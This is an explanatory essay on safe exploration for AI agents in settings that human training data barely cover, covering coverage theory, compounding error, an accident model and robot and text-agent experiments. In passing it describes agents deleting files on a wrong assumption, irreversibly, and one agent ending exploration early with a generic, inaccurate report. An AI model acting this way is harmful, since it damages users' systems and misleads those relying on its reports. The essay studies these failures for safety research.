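# Gaps in Human Data for Novel Tools, Robot Bodies and Environments

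## Exploration accidents, pretrained models and the limits of human data

Many AI agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer or moving a robot arm, are built on a model already trained on a very large body of human-made data, including text, code, images and recordings of people operating machines. This pretraining gives the model a pretrained prior, meaning expectations about which actions are good and what they will cause, before it has any experience of the task at hand. The training data contain an enormous amount about sending email but almost nothing about the control software of one particular factory. A data gap is a setting for which the training data contain few or no human demonstrations or descriptions of competent action. Unfamiliar software, live server systems, laboratory instruments and new robot bodies can all be data gaps. An agent in such a setting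 may have to learn by trial and error what its training did not cover, and some attempts do damage.

### Learning by trying

Suppose a cleaning robot starts with no knowledge of offices, mops or water. It has cameras and joint sensors to measure its current situation, motors that it can command, and a score, called the reward, that rises when the floor gets cleaner. The rule it uses to choose a command in each situation is its policy. At first the policy is close to random and the arm flails. Occasionally the arm drags the mop across a stain, the reward rises, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make similar movements more likely. After a great many repetitions, the robot learns to mop. This process is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's *Introduction* to its course Spinning Up in Deep RL describes as teaching agents to solve tasks by trial and error.

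A robot that always repeated the best movement it had found so far would keep using the first tolerable way of mopping. To learn how its setting works, it has to explore by taking actions whose results are uncertain. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* explains that one simple way to explore is to pick an action at random. Under a common rule called epsilon-greedy, the robot takes the best-known action most of the time and a random one on a small fraction of steps. Another rule, R-max, assigns each action an optimistic value until the robot has tried it. Neither rule accounts for danger, so the robot treats an electrical socket and the floor under a desk alike if it has not yet mopped either. Trial and error without prior knowledge of which actions are promising or safe is called uninformed exploration.

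### The safe exploration problem

The example of the mop and the socket comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which uses it to introduce one of five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour of machine learning systems. In this problem, the harm arises during learning. Even if a designer has specified exactly the right objective, the agent can cause harm by acting before it has the data to act well. The worst outcome in an Atari game is some lost points, but a real robot can destroy itself or get into a state it cannot leave. Amodei and colleagues also mention helicopters that hit the ground and industrial control systems that cause serious trouble. They warn that more sophisticated exploration could do more harm than random actions, because an agent that follows a bad plan consistently gets further with it.

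Engineers often try to prevent exploration accidents by hard-coding safeguards, such as a routine that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is hardly the case for an agent running a power grid.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the problem a precise form. Let $\pi_n$ be the agent's policy in its $n$-th episode, an episode being one attempt from a starting state to a reset. Let $J_r$ be the expected total reward of a policy, $J_c$ its expected total cost, where cost counts harm, and $d$ a safety budget. The agent should keep the sum

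$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(J_r(\pi^{*})-J_r(\pi_n)\bigr)$$

small, subject to

$$J_c(\pi_n)\le d\quad\text{for every } n=1,\dots,N,$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy that stays within the budget. Clumsy early episodes merely add to a total, and later ones can keep it from growing much further. The condition on cost allows no such averaging: it binds in the very first episode, when the agent has the least information. Wendl and colleagues still call this a major challenge in practice. Methods with proofs of safety struggle on complex tasks, they write, while methods that scale typically fail to keep the agent safe during learning.

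An agent needs prior knowledge to anticipate danger without running into it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them. Very little knowledge of tigers is enough to tell which is safer. They propose demonstrations as one remedy, alongside simulators, human approval and others. If a learning algorithm receives records of an expert doing the task nearly perfectly, the agent may not need to explore at all. If it does, a small set of demonstrations could still provide a baseline policy, and designers could limit how far later exploration strays from it. The cleaning robot would then experiment with the angle and pressure of a stroke that already cleans floors, and recordings of a janitor at work would not lead it to put a wet mop in an electrical socket.

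### The argument from demonstrations at scale

Pretraining looks like this proposal carried out on a scale that nobody planned for in 2016. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, machine learning experts class it as imitation learning because the model learns to imitate human authors. Those authors recorded how they fixed servers and wired circuits, and also wrote warnings, accident reports and advice to make a backup first. Training on this text exposes a model to written descriptions of dangers, such as tigers and electrical sockets.

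The prior can also help with tasks that are not in the data. In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao (2025) argues that priors may be the most important part of reinforcement learning, although researchers spent decades concentrating on algorithms and began nearly every experiment from scratch. He writes that OpenAI's early attempts to turn the whole computer into a training game never came close to solving web navigation because they lacked language pretraining. He argues that reasoning lets the prior help with new tasks, because an agent that can think "the dungeon is dangerous and I need a weapon" before it moves can apply general knowledge to a game it has never played.

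If so, exploration accidents should become less common, because the agent needs fewer tries and the tries it does make stay close to what competent people do. Aray, a researcher who worked on OpenAI's Safety Gym test environments, suggested in a LessWrong discussion that, for now, gains in learning efficiency are probably also gains in safe exploration. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* that expert recordings show mostly safe behaviour, so a robot model that imitates them may also learn some caution. Evan Hubinger, whose post *Exploring Safe Exploration* Aray was answering, argues that a model that makes mistakes by the standard of its own goals is not yet capable enough. On that view, ordinary work on building better models will reduce the problem whether or not anyone works on safety.

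### Where the human data stop

The argument depends on the human data covering the setting in which the agent acts. According to the objection, an agent in a setting the data do not cover is as uninformed as the untrained cleaning robot, so its exploration is again prone to accidents.

Yao writes that language pretraining gave models good priors for conversation but weaker ones for controlling computers or playing video games, which are further from Internet text. CALM, his early game-playing agent built on a pretrained language model, needed millions of training steps to improve at a single text game and did not transfer to others. By 2025, though, he counted mouse-and-keyboard control among the tasks that pretraining combined with reasoning could handle, so a gap of this sort can close within a few years. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) argues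 more broadly that the field still lacks a prior that makes pretraining useful across arbitrary environments. That standard is demanding, since real tools and real robots share far more structure with one another than randomly generated environments do. *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that language models can guide a robot's exploration by proposing actions, but that the method succeeds only if the proposals are good.

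"Missing data" can mean four different things, and they call for different evidence.

An agent may not know what a program's commands, buttons and fields do. A button labelled "Clear" might empty a form or delete the record behind it. The button does the same thing in every copy of the program, so one manual or a handful of recordings can teach its function to every agent that uses the program.

The configuration of a single installation is harder to learn in advance. An agent may know a database program well but not know which of a company's two servers holds the live customer records. No public text contains that fact, so training on more public text would not supply it. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, describe a harmless example in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks. The agent must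 turn on a red light bulb, and its instructions say to focus on the bulb and then build a circuit. The bulb is in another room, but the agent issues the focus command anyway, fails, and keeps doing so through further training while its score stagnates. It does not know where the bulb is, though nothing suggests that it lacks general knowledge of bulbs and circuits. Missing information is only part of the explanation, because Liu and colleagues attribute the stagnation partly to the training method, which passes only a score from one attempt to the next. The example also doesn't fully fit the objection, because the agent hardly explores at all, rather than falling back on random trial and error.

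Hidden state is a fact about a system that determines what an action will do but that the agent cannot observe directly, such as the pressure inside a sealed vessel or the wear on a valve. Unlike a configuration, it usually isn't written down anywhere on the site, and it can change between measurements. The agent has to infer it, and can get it wrong without any outward sign. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that overloads a power grid because it confidently but wrongly believes that a region is short of power.

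For robots, human data may also lack the link between commands and movement. The same number sent to two arms with different joints produces different motions, and written text describes this poorly. An experiment by Tölle and colleagues suggests how much this link matters. They fine-tuned Octo, a general-purpose robot model, on air hockey demonstrations from an expert controller that stayed within the safety limits. The model output a desired velocity for the tip of the arm, and separate software converted that into joint movements. On the physical robot, the model violated the limits heavily, and the violations grew as fine-tuning continued. This is evidence against the hope that a model trained on safe demonstrations will act safely. Recordings of an expert that never hits the table contain little information about how close is too close, or how to recover once the arm has drifted there.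 The result comes from one task on one robot, and strictly it isn't an example of a data gap, since the model had demonstrations of that task.

### New names and real gaps

A product released after a model's training ended does not always create a data gap. A new email program has an inbox and a reply button like the old ones, so an agent can use it in the same way. A tool that doesn't closely resemble earlier ones may come with good documentation, and a manual given to the agent at the time of use provides much of what it would have learned from training data. Liu and colleagues report that an agent trained with their method, which keeps written tips from earlier attempts, adapted to tasks outside its training within a few trials and without any change to the underlying model. The tests were in simulation, where mistakes do no damage, but they show that an agent equipped to learn from its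 attempts can adapt quickly to an unfamiliar task.

Human data can also have gaps for a well-known database program if it is set up in an unusual way. Such a gap is probably more dangerous than one in an obviously new tool, because nothing about the program prompts the agent to check. Release dates are therefore a poor guide to where the gaps are. It makes more sense to ask whether the training data and any documents the agent has at hand are enough to distinguish actions that work from those that fail and those that do damage.

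### Failing, assuming and causing harm

The agent that looked for the red bulb in the wrong room failed at its task but hurt nobody, so its failure was not an accident, which is unintended harm caused by an agent's action. Most experiments on unfamiliar settings report success rates. A low success rate shows that agents often fail in those settings, but it does not by itself measure danger. An agent that stops and asks for help at the first surprise would be safe but have a low success rate.

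Acting confidently on a wrong assumption is a third outcome, and it can lead to a minor loss or an accident, depending on the surroundings. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) describes the basic difficulty of exploration as finding valuable states efficiently instead of prematurely exploiting inferior strategies. For a pretrained agent, premature exploitation means acting on prior expectations before gathering enough information about the setting. The bulb-seeking agent did this and lost some points. Suppose another agent deletes a folder because it believes the folder holds test data, when it actually holds the accounts. If there is a backup, someone loses an afternoon restoring the files. Without one, the deletion is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects with the means available, and the same mistaken belief has caused an accident.

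Harm also comes in degrees. Aray contrasts a robot arm that crashes into a table, which everyone calls an accident, with one that moves in a way that wears out its joints sooner than necessary. Few would call the wear an accident, but the arm's owner would still prefer to avoid it.

### Exploring in training and in use

Hubinger's post distinguishes two kinds of exploration. In across-episode exploration, the learning algorithm makes the agent give up some reward in the current attempt to collect data that will improve later ones. In within-episode exploration, the agent gathers information it needs for the current attempt, as when the cleaning robot opens cupboards to find the mop. He argues that research on safe exploration is mainly about making across-episode exploration less harmful, and that this matters most when the agent learns in the real world, where collecting data about car crashes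 could mean crashing an actual car.

Exploration across episodes happens mostly in training. It takes a great many tries, but developers can often choose where they happen and use a simulator or spare machine that can be reset after each disaster. Exploration in deployment usually consists of a few attempts within one job, on equipment and data that belong to somebody, with no reset. The argument from demonstrations at scale therefore includes two separate claims. The first is that training will need fewer dangerous tries, and the second is that a deployed agent will rarely have to figure out a situation by experiment. The second claim is more vulnerable to data gaps, because the agent may first encounter a customer's network configuration or the state of a particular instrument on the job.

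Aray expects the boundary between episodes to weaken and eventually become obsolete, because people learn without one. The memory method of Liu and colleagues is already a partial step in that direction. The agent reviews a finished attempt, writes itself a tip and consults that tip on the next attempt, without retraining. An agent that works like this in a customer's system continues its trial and error there after release.

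## How data coverage sets the cost and danger of trial and error

An agent in an unfamiliar setting may still succeed if it can try often enough. How many tries it needs depends on coverage, which is the probability the pretrained model gives to actions, or sequences of actions, that would succeed. A model that produces the right command half the time needs two tries on average. One that produces it once in a thousand times needs about a thousand, and any of the failures could break something.

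### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define coverage relative to the number of attempts an agent can afford. Their coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

$x$ is a prompt, such as the description of a job, drawn from a distribution of prompts $\mu$, and $y$ is a response, which can be a single answer or a whole series of commands. $\pi_D(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that response under the process that generated the training data, $\hat\pi(y\mid x)$ is its probability under the trained model, and $N$ is the number of attempts. The fraction is how many times rarer a response is in the model than in the data. The profile is the chance that a response drawn from the data is at least $N$ times rarer in the model, so a small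 value means good coverage.

Suppose administrators restart a service by one procedure 60% of the time and by another 40%. A model gives the first procedure a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.001, and assigns the rest to commands that don't work. Dividing the administrators' frequencies by the model's probabilities gives ratios of 1.2 and 400. An agent with 100 attempts probably won't try the second procedure, whose ratio is above 100, so the profile is 0.4. With 1,000 attempts, the agent will probably try both procedures, and the profile is zero because both ratios are below 1,000.

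The profile matters because of a simple method called best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the model produces $N$ responses and a checker keeps the best one. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for this method to work. Their result holds when any policy that is good at the task takes the place of $\pi_D$. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is then at most one half and the model produces at least $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ responses, the expected score falls short of that policy's by at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\varepsilon$. With $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that means 922 responses.

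They also prove a converse, that for any model there is some task on which best-of-$N$ falls short by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. If the only correct responses are those at least $2N$ times rarer under the model than under the good policy, then $N$ draws from the model find one at most half as often as a single draw from the good policy does. This is a worst case. A particular task may have other solutions that the model does cover, and then the missing ones do no harm.

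According to Chen and colleagues, training tends to produce good coverage of whatever is in the data, but they assume that the data contain successful responses to the task with some minimum probability. Without that, they see little hope. A data gap violates this assumption, so the theory gives no reason to expect a model's general quality to make up for the missing examples. Developers also can't rely on the usual training statistics to reveal the problem. In a graph-reasoning experiment, the model's average divergence from the data distribution kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse.

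### Paying in computation or in attempts

Producing a thousand candidate commands is harmless if nobody runs them. The danger comes from trying them out, so it matters which of the two poor coverage makes more expensive. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count them separately: $T_{\text{comp}}$ is the number of responses the learner draws from a model, and $T_{\text{data}}$ is the number it submits for a reward. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between the best policy $\pi^{*}$ and the pretrained model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

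$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Roughly, this is how many responses the pretrained model must produce before a good one turns up by chance. Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm in their framework needs

$$T_{\text{comp}}\gtrsim\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\,e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the pretrained model. No clever search gets around this bound. The number of rewarded attempts has no such floor. Ordinary methods, which wait for good responses to appear by chance, do need a number of attempts that grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$. Methods that deliberately choose informative responses can manage with a number that doesn't depend on coverage at all, and the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, SpannerSampling, combines this with a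 computing cost that stays polynomial in $C_{\text{cov}}$.

In principle, then, an agent with poor data coverage could do most of its searching in computation and risk only a few real attempts. However, the proofs apply only to a simplified class of models and assume that the learner already has features that can express the best policy. An agent using a new instrument may not know which features matter. The analysis also treats each task as one response followed by one reward, so it leaves out anything the agent breaks partway through.

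### Long tasks and compounding error

Many jobs require a series of correct steps. If an agent gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it completes the series with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, and needs about three attempts on average. At 0.5 per step, it succeeds with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, and needs 1,024 attempts on average. A moderate loss of coverage at each step can therefore make a long task almost impossible to complete by trial and error.

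With feedback at every step, an agent that can redo a failed step without starting over needs an average of only 20 step attempts in the second case. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind for language models. Under additional assumptions, exploring piece by piece depends on coverage of single tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, rather than coverage of whole responses. This suits text because a program can always go back to a half-written answer, but an agent can't undo some physical actions, such as mixing two chemicals.

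The multiplication also overstates the problem when steps are not independent. An agent that understands a procedure tends to get all of it right, while one that misunderstands it tends to fail early. In the graph-reasoning task of Chen and colleagues, the average divergence from the data grew in proportion to sequence length, but at the end of training the coverage profile did not depend on length. This shows that long tasks can be well covered, but it was one artificial task for which the model had plenty of examples, so it does not show how often long tasks are well covered in a data gap.

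Imitation has its own difficulty with long tasks. In behavioural cloning, a policy learns to reproduce the actions in a set of demonstrations. A small mistake can take it into a situation that the demonstrator never got into, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. This is compounding error. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, restate a standard bound from Rajaraman and colleagues:

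$$J(\pi_E)-\mathbb{E}\left[J(\hat\pi_{\text{BC}})\right]\lesssim\frac{H^2S\log T}{T}.$$

Here $J$ is expected total reward, $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, and $\hat\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is the cloned policy. $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ is the number of distinct states, and $T$ is the number of recorded demonstrations. Each step is worth at most one unit of reward. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

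The bound contains $H^2$ because there are $H$ steps at which the policy may meet a state that no recording shows, and each time it may lose the reward from all the remaining steps, which is at most $H$. The chance of meeting such a state at any given step is on the order of $S/T$. Ignoring the logarithm, a task twice as long needs about four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. Rajaraman and colleagues also showed that, in the worst case, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. Policies often lose less reward than this on real tasks, since many mistakes are easy to recover from. The bound also measures only lost reward, so it describes how quickly imitation can fail but not how often the failures do damage.

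### When the accident comes first

A small model shows how coverage affects danger. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, causes an irreversible accident with probability $h$, and otherwise fails harmlessly, so that the agent can try again. An accident on attempt $k+1$ requires $k$ harmless failures first. Adding up all the possibilities gives

$$\Pr(\text{accident before success})=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-p-h)^k\,h=\frac{h}{p+h}.$$

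The average number of attempts before one or the other happens is $1/(p+h)$. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Success per attempt ($p$) | Accident per attempt ($h$) | Average attempts | Accident comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 1.7 | 0.17% |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 48 | 4.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 25 | 50% |

Each attempt in the second row is as dangerous as in the first, but the overall risk is almost 29 times higher because the agent is exposed to that small danger for longer. This part of the objection about data gaps holds even for an agent whose individual actions are fairly careful. The agent in the third row also can't tell dangerous actions from useful ones, so its behavior is much closer to uninformed exploration.

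The model assumes that $p$ and $h$ stay the same across attempts, that attempts are independent, that the agent recognises success, and that it never gives up. A competent agent would violate several of these assumptions, mostly to its advantage. If the agent in the second row stops after five attempts, its risk of an accident falls from 4.8% to about 0.5%. But it then succeeds only about 10% of the time, and somebody else has to do the job in the remaining cases.

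Learning is better because it reduces the risk without making the agent give up on the task. If each harmless failure teaches the agent enough to double its chance of success, from 0.02 up to a ceiling of 0.64, the risk is again about 0.5%, and the agent nearly always succeeds eventually. Asking for help also lowers the risk, by adding another way for the attempts to end. If the agent hands the job to a person with probability $q$ on each attempt, the risk is $h/(p+q+h)$, which is also about 0.5% for $q=0.2$.

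Other departures make things worse. If an agent keeps repeating the same wrong assumption, its real chance of success may be zero, yet each try is still dangerous. A failure may also leave the system in a worse state, which raises $h$. And if a fatal action looks just like a safe one, the agent gets its first informative example from the accident itself, too late to avoid it.

### Changing a model's starting probability

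If coverage determines how much trial and error a model needs, changing it should change what the model can learn. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, using an exact film quotation about life and a box of chocolates as the target. They made one version of each model more likely to produce the quotation by training it further on film lines, with the target making up one example in five. They trained another version to avoid it. Then they applied reinforcement learning to both versions and to the unaltered model, rewarding only the complete quotation. The table shows how often each produced it in 10,000 samples before and after this training.

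| Model | Raised | Unaltered | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

A model that never produced the quotation never received a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The largest model was among those that failed, which suggests that size does not make up for a lack of coverage of the particular behaviour. Unaltered Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 training steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. Clay and colleagues write that unaltered Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, although their figures show a rise from 0.48% to 10%.

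They repeated the experiment with one problem from a 2025 mathematics competition and the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The unaltered model solved it in 3.92% of 128 samples at first and in 10.2% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the right answer. The version with a raised starting probability went from 26.6% to 85.9%. The unaltered model started at nearly the same level as Qwen2-7B had in the quotation task but finished far below it. A low starting probability makes learning harder, but these results don't support a single threshold for predicting whether reinforcement learning will work.

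Partial credit made a large difference. When the reward also counted five intermediate results, the unaltered model solved the mathematics problem 92.2% of the time. On the quotation, a reward for getting closer to the right wording brought Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%. So reinforcement learning can teach behaviour that the pretrained model almost never shows, if the reward increases with partial progress. For the mathematics problem, however, the researchers could list the intermediate results because they knew the solution. Someone who can list the equivalent steps for using an unfamiliar laboratory instrument already has much of the knowledge that the missing demonstrations would have supplied.

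These experiments used only text, with one quotation and one problem, and wrong answers caused no harm. They are good evidence about how coverage affects learning, but they provide no evidence about accidents. They do show how the long runs of failed attempts in the accident model could arise in practice.

### Coverage in robot policies

Robots are a harder case, because each attempt takes time and can damage equipment. Wagenmaker and colleagues define demonstrator action coverage for policies that learned from recordings. A policy $\pi$ has it with parameter $\gamma>0$ if

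$$\pi(a\mid s)\ge\gamma\,\pi_E(a\mid s)$$

for every state $s$, action $a$ and step of the task. The policy may need $1/\gamma$ times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce one of the demonstrator's actions. Ordinary behavioural cloning offers no useful guarantee here, since it can give an action that happens to be missing from the recordings a probability of zero. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a case in which, with too few recordings, this happens to an essential action at least half the time, and practice that stays within the policy's own actions can never bring it up to the demonstrator's level.

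Their alternative, posterior behavioural cloning, widens the range of actions where the recordings leave doubt about what the demonstrator would do. In a simple setting with $A$ possible actions, suppose the recordings contain state $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times and action $a$ in that state $n(s,a)$ times. The method mixes the ordinary clone with a policy close to

$$\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}.$$

If there are three possible actions and all nine recordings show the same one, cloning gives that action a probability of 1 and the others 0, while this formula gives $10/12$, $1/12$ and $1/12$. With 900 such recordings, the two results would be almost the same. For real robots, the method trains many predictors on resampled versions of the recordings and adds more noise to the actions for which their predictions differ.

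In simulation, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained policies on 16 manipulation tasks, either by cloning or by a new method, and then let them practise. A scoring model learned from the outcomes of 2,000 attempts and chose among several actions that the policy proposed at each step. With practice, success rose from 22.2% to 36.3% for cloning and from 23.5% to 63.4% for the new method. They also tested a real robot arm with only ten human demonstrations of putting toy corn in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, success rose from 3 to 5 out of 20 with cloning and from 7 to 13 out of 20 with the new method. Twenty trials is a small sample, but the direction of the result agrees with the simulations.

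One of their comparisons, on a simulated lifting task, helps to explain the gain. They used one policy to collect the practice data and another to propose actions afterwards. Collecting data with cloning and proposing actions with the wider policy gave 82.7%, about the same as using the wider policy for both. The reverse gave 29.4%. On this task, the benefit came from better actions to choose from, and more adventurous practice added little. This suggests that some of the advantage of coverage doesn't require riskier data collection.

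Adding noise around familiar actions may not be enough when the situation is new. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TMRL*, add noise to the policy's inputs during pretraining. This makes similar situations harder to tell apart, so the policy reuses whole movements from one in another. During later reinforcement learning, the agent controls the amount of noise. Hong and colleagues tested the pretrained policies on a simulated cube-moving task with starting positions outside the training data. Ordinary cloning and posterior behavioural cloning failed from every starting position, however many attempts they had, while the policy pretrained with noisy inputs succeeded from some. With reinforcement learning, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

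Hong and colleagues then adapted a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements, to three tasks on real robot arms. In one, the robot had to put a sausage in a pot, but the pretrained model reached for a carrot almost every time. By controlling the noise, they achieved near-perfect success on the tasks within an hour of experiment time. A method that could only choose among the pretrained model's usual actions learned none of the three.

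Coverage can also disappear during ordinary pretraining, as Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, found by testing robot policies at many points along the way. They measured pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts from the same starting condition succeeds. If $q(c)$ is the chance of success from condition $c$, then

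$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_c\left[1-(1-q(c))^k\right].$$

Across simulated tasks, pass@$k$ for large $k$ peaked early and then declined, while pass@1 held steady or kept rising. For one threading task, Sun and colleagues made 32 attempts from each of 500 starting conditions. Late in training, the policy became more reliable from many of these conditions, but the number from which all 32 attempts failed also grew. The policies increasingly fit the particular recordings they were trained on, and their errors on new data grew most where similar recordings were scarce. A similar narrowing, called exploration collapse, can occur during reinforcement learning.

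This matters for the accident model, which used a single value of $p$, because agents with the same average success rate can have very different accident rates. Suppose two agents both succeed on 50% of first attempts. One has a 50% chance on every attempt in every setting, while the other always succeeds in half of all settings and never in the rest. With $h=0.001$ in every setting where success is uncertain or impossible, the first agent has an accident before succeeding about 0.2% of the time. If the second agent keeps trying, it eventually has an accident in every setting where it can't succeed, which is half of them.

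Lost coverage also made later learning harder. Sun and colleagues took an earlier version and the final version of each policy, added each version's successful attempts to the training data, and trained a new policy from each. On the threading task, the new policy trained with the earlier version's successes scored 37.1% on pass@1 and 88.6% on pass@32, compared with 32.1% and 81.2% for the one trained with the final version's. On a real robot pushing a T-shaped block, the version from epoch 46 beat the one from epoch 200 by 10 percentage points on pass@1 and 20 on pass@5, over 20 starting positions. Longer training reduced both reliability and coverage in this test, so it was overtraining rather than a tradeoff between the two.

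Sun and colleagues also tried posterior behavioural cloning, which preserved coverage but lowered pass@1, the rate of first-try success, on some tasks. Wagenmaker and colleagues found no such loss in their own tests, so a wider range of actions may sometimes, but not always, reduce first-try success. Artificial pairs of observations and actions worked better for Sun and colleagues, keeping coverage high without reducing first-try success.

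### Successful actions and dangerous ones

None of these measures captures how likely an agent is to do damage. The coverage profile measures whether the model could produce the responses in the data, but not what else it might produce. Two agents might both choose the right command 30% of the time, but one runs harmless status checks in the remaining 70% while the other sometimes runs commands that delete files. They have the same $p$ and the same coverage, but very different values of $h$.

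Competent people rarely demonstrate disasters, so demonstrations are a poor source for the missing information, as they were for the air hockey robot of Tölle and colleagues. A technician who knows that a valve must stay closed leaves it closed in every recording. The recordings would look the same if the valve were irrelevant, or if opening it worked but took longer. An agent that learns only from these recordings can learn what the technician does without learning which alternatives are dangerous.

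Methods that widen coverage can increase the danger of trial and error. The formula for posterior behavioural cloning gives every unrecorded action in a state the same probability, whether the action is useful or dangerous. Suppose wider coverage doubles an agent's chance of success on each attempt from 0.02 to 0.04 but raises its chance of an accident from 0.001 to 0.004. The agent finishes sooner, but the probability that an accident comes first rises from 4.8% to 9.1%. Hong and colleagues warn that the broader range of actions in their method can lead to unsafe behaviour, and that the method needs a safety filter or a model that predicts consequences for reliable use.

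Warnings and accident reports in a language model's training text can fill in some of what demonstrations leave out, but only if they apply to the agent's equipment and the agent recognises that they do. In Clay and colleagues' suppressed models, the target command stayed at 0% through later reinforcement learning. This suggests that developers could also train an agent not to use a command they know is dangerous, though in a data gap they may not know which command to suppress.

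## What agents do in environments they do not recognise

In experiments, language-model agents rarely try things at random in unfamiliar settings, although the objection about data gaps implies that they would, like the untrained cleaning robot. Weaker agents tend to repeat familiar actions, give up early or keep acting on a wrong assumption. The strongest recent ones can work out an unfamiliar game deliberately, often in fewer moves than people need.

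*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated kitchen that had to cool a mug with a fridge and then put it on a coffee machine. The cooling command works only if the agent is standing at the fridge. The agent gave the right command from the wrong place, received the reply "Nothing happens", and repeated the command until it had used up its 100 steps. An agent acting at random might instead have opened a drawer, picked up an egg and closed the drawer again. One that gathered information deliberately would have checked where it was standing after the command failed, then walked to the fridge.

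Some of these behaviours are more dangerous than others. Random actions can affect anything within reach, including controls that no one should touch. Repeating a command that has no effect mostly wastes time. Acting on a wrong assumption can be worse, because every command may succeed while the agent changes the wrong thing. Gathering information is usually the safest behaviour if the agent can do it by looking, but it is less safe if the agent must use a control to learn what that control does.

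### Exploring without a task

Success rates don't show how an agent explores, so Ye and colleagues measured exploration separately. For each simulated environment they listed $M$ checkpoints $c_1,\dots,c_M$, which are things a competent explorer should discover, such as a room, an object or an action that works on that object. If $\tau$ is the record of what the agent did and observed, its Exploration Checkpoint Coverage is

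$$\mathrm{ECC}(\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[c_i\in\tau],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c_i\in\tau]$ is 1 if the record contains checkpoint $c_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The checkpoints come from the simulator's internal state, and a program finds them in the record by matching text. Despite the name, this is different from the coverage profile, which concerns the probabilities a model gives to responses. ECC counts what an agent actually found.

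Ye and colleagues placed agents in three text simulations: ScienceWorld, the household simulation ALFWorld, and TextCraft, in which players gather materials and combine them using hidden recipes. The agents had no task and were told to explore freely for up to 100 steps and to stop when they had seen enough. The table gives ECC as a percentage. "Task training" means reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks.

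| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3 | 32.1 | 15.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with task training | 11.2 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-4B with task training | 32.8 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 18.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 36.8 | 33.7 | 22.1 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3 | 38.7 | 57.6 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 82.5 | 89.5 |

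The smaller models often stopped early or got stuck in loops. Qwen2.5-7B with task training stopped after fewer than 12 steps on average in every simulation. In one bedroom, a task-trained agent looked around once and reported that it was done. It then wrote a generic description of a household, which ended by stating that the agent still needed to explore.

Stopping early does not explain all of the differences. In ScienceWorld, LLaMA3.1-8B and Claude Opus 4.5 both used about 98 steps, but LLaMA found 33.7% of the checkpoints and Claude found 89.3%. How much an agent learns per action matters for safety because every action in a real system carries some risk.

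Task training lowered average ECC by about ten percentage points for both Qwen models, even though it gave them more experience of this kind of environment. So a lack of data can't be the only cause of poor exploration. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks has little incentive to look at anything that seems irrelevant to the task, and it may keep that habit when it has no task.

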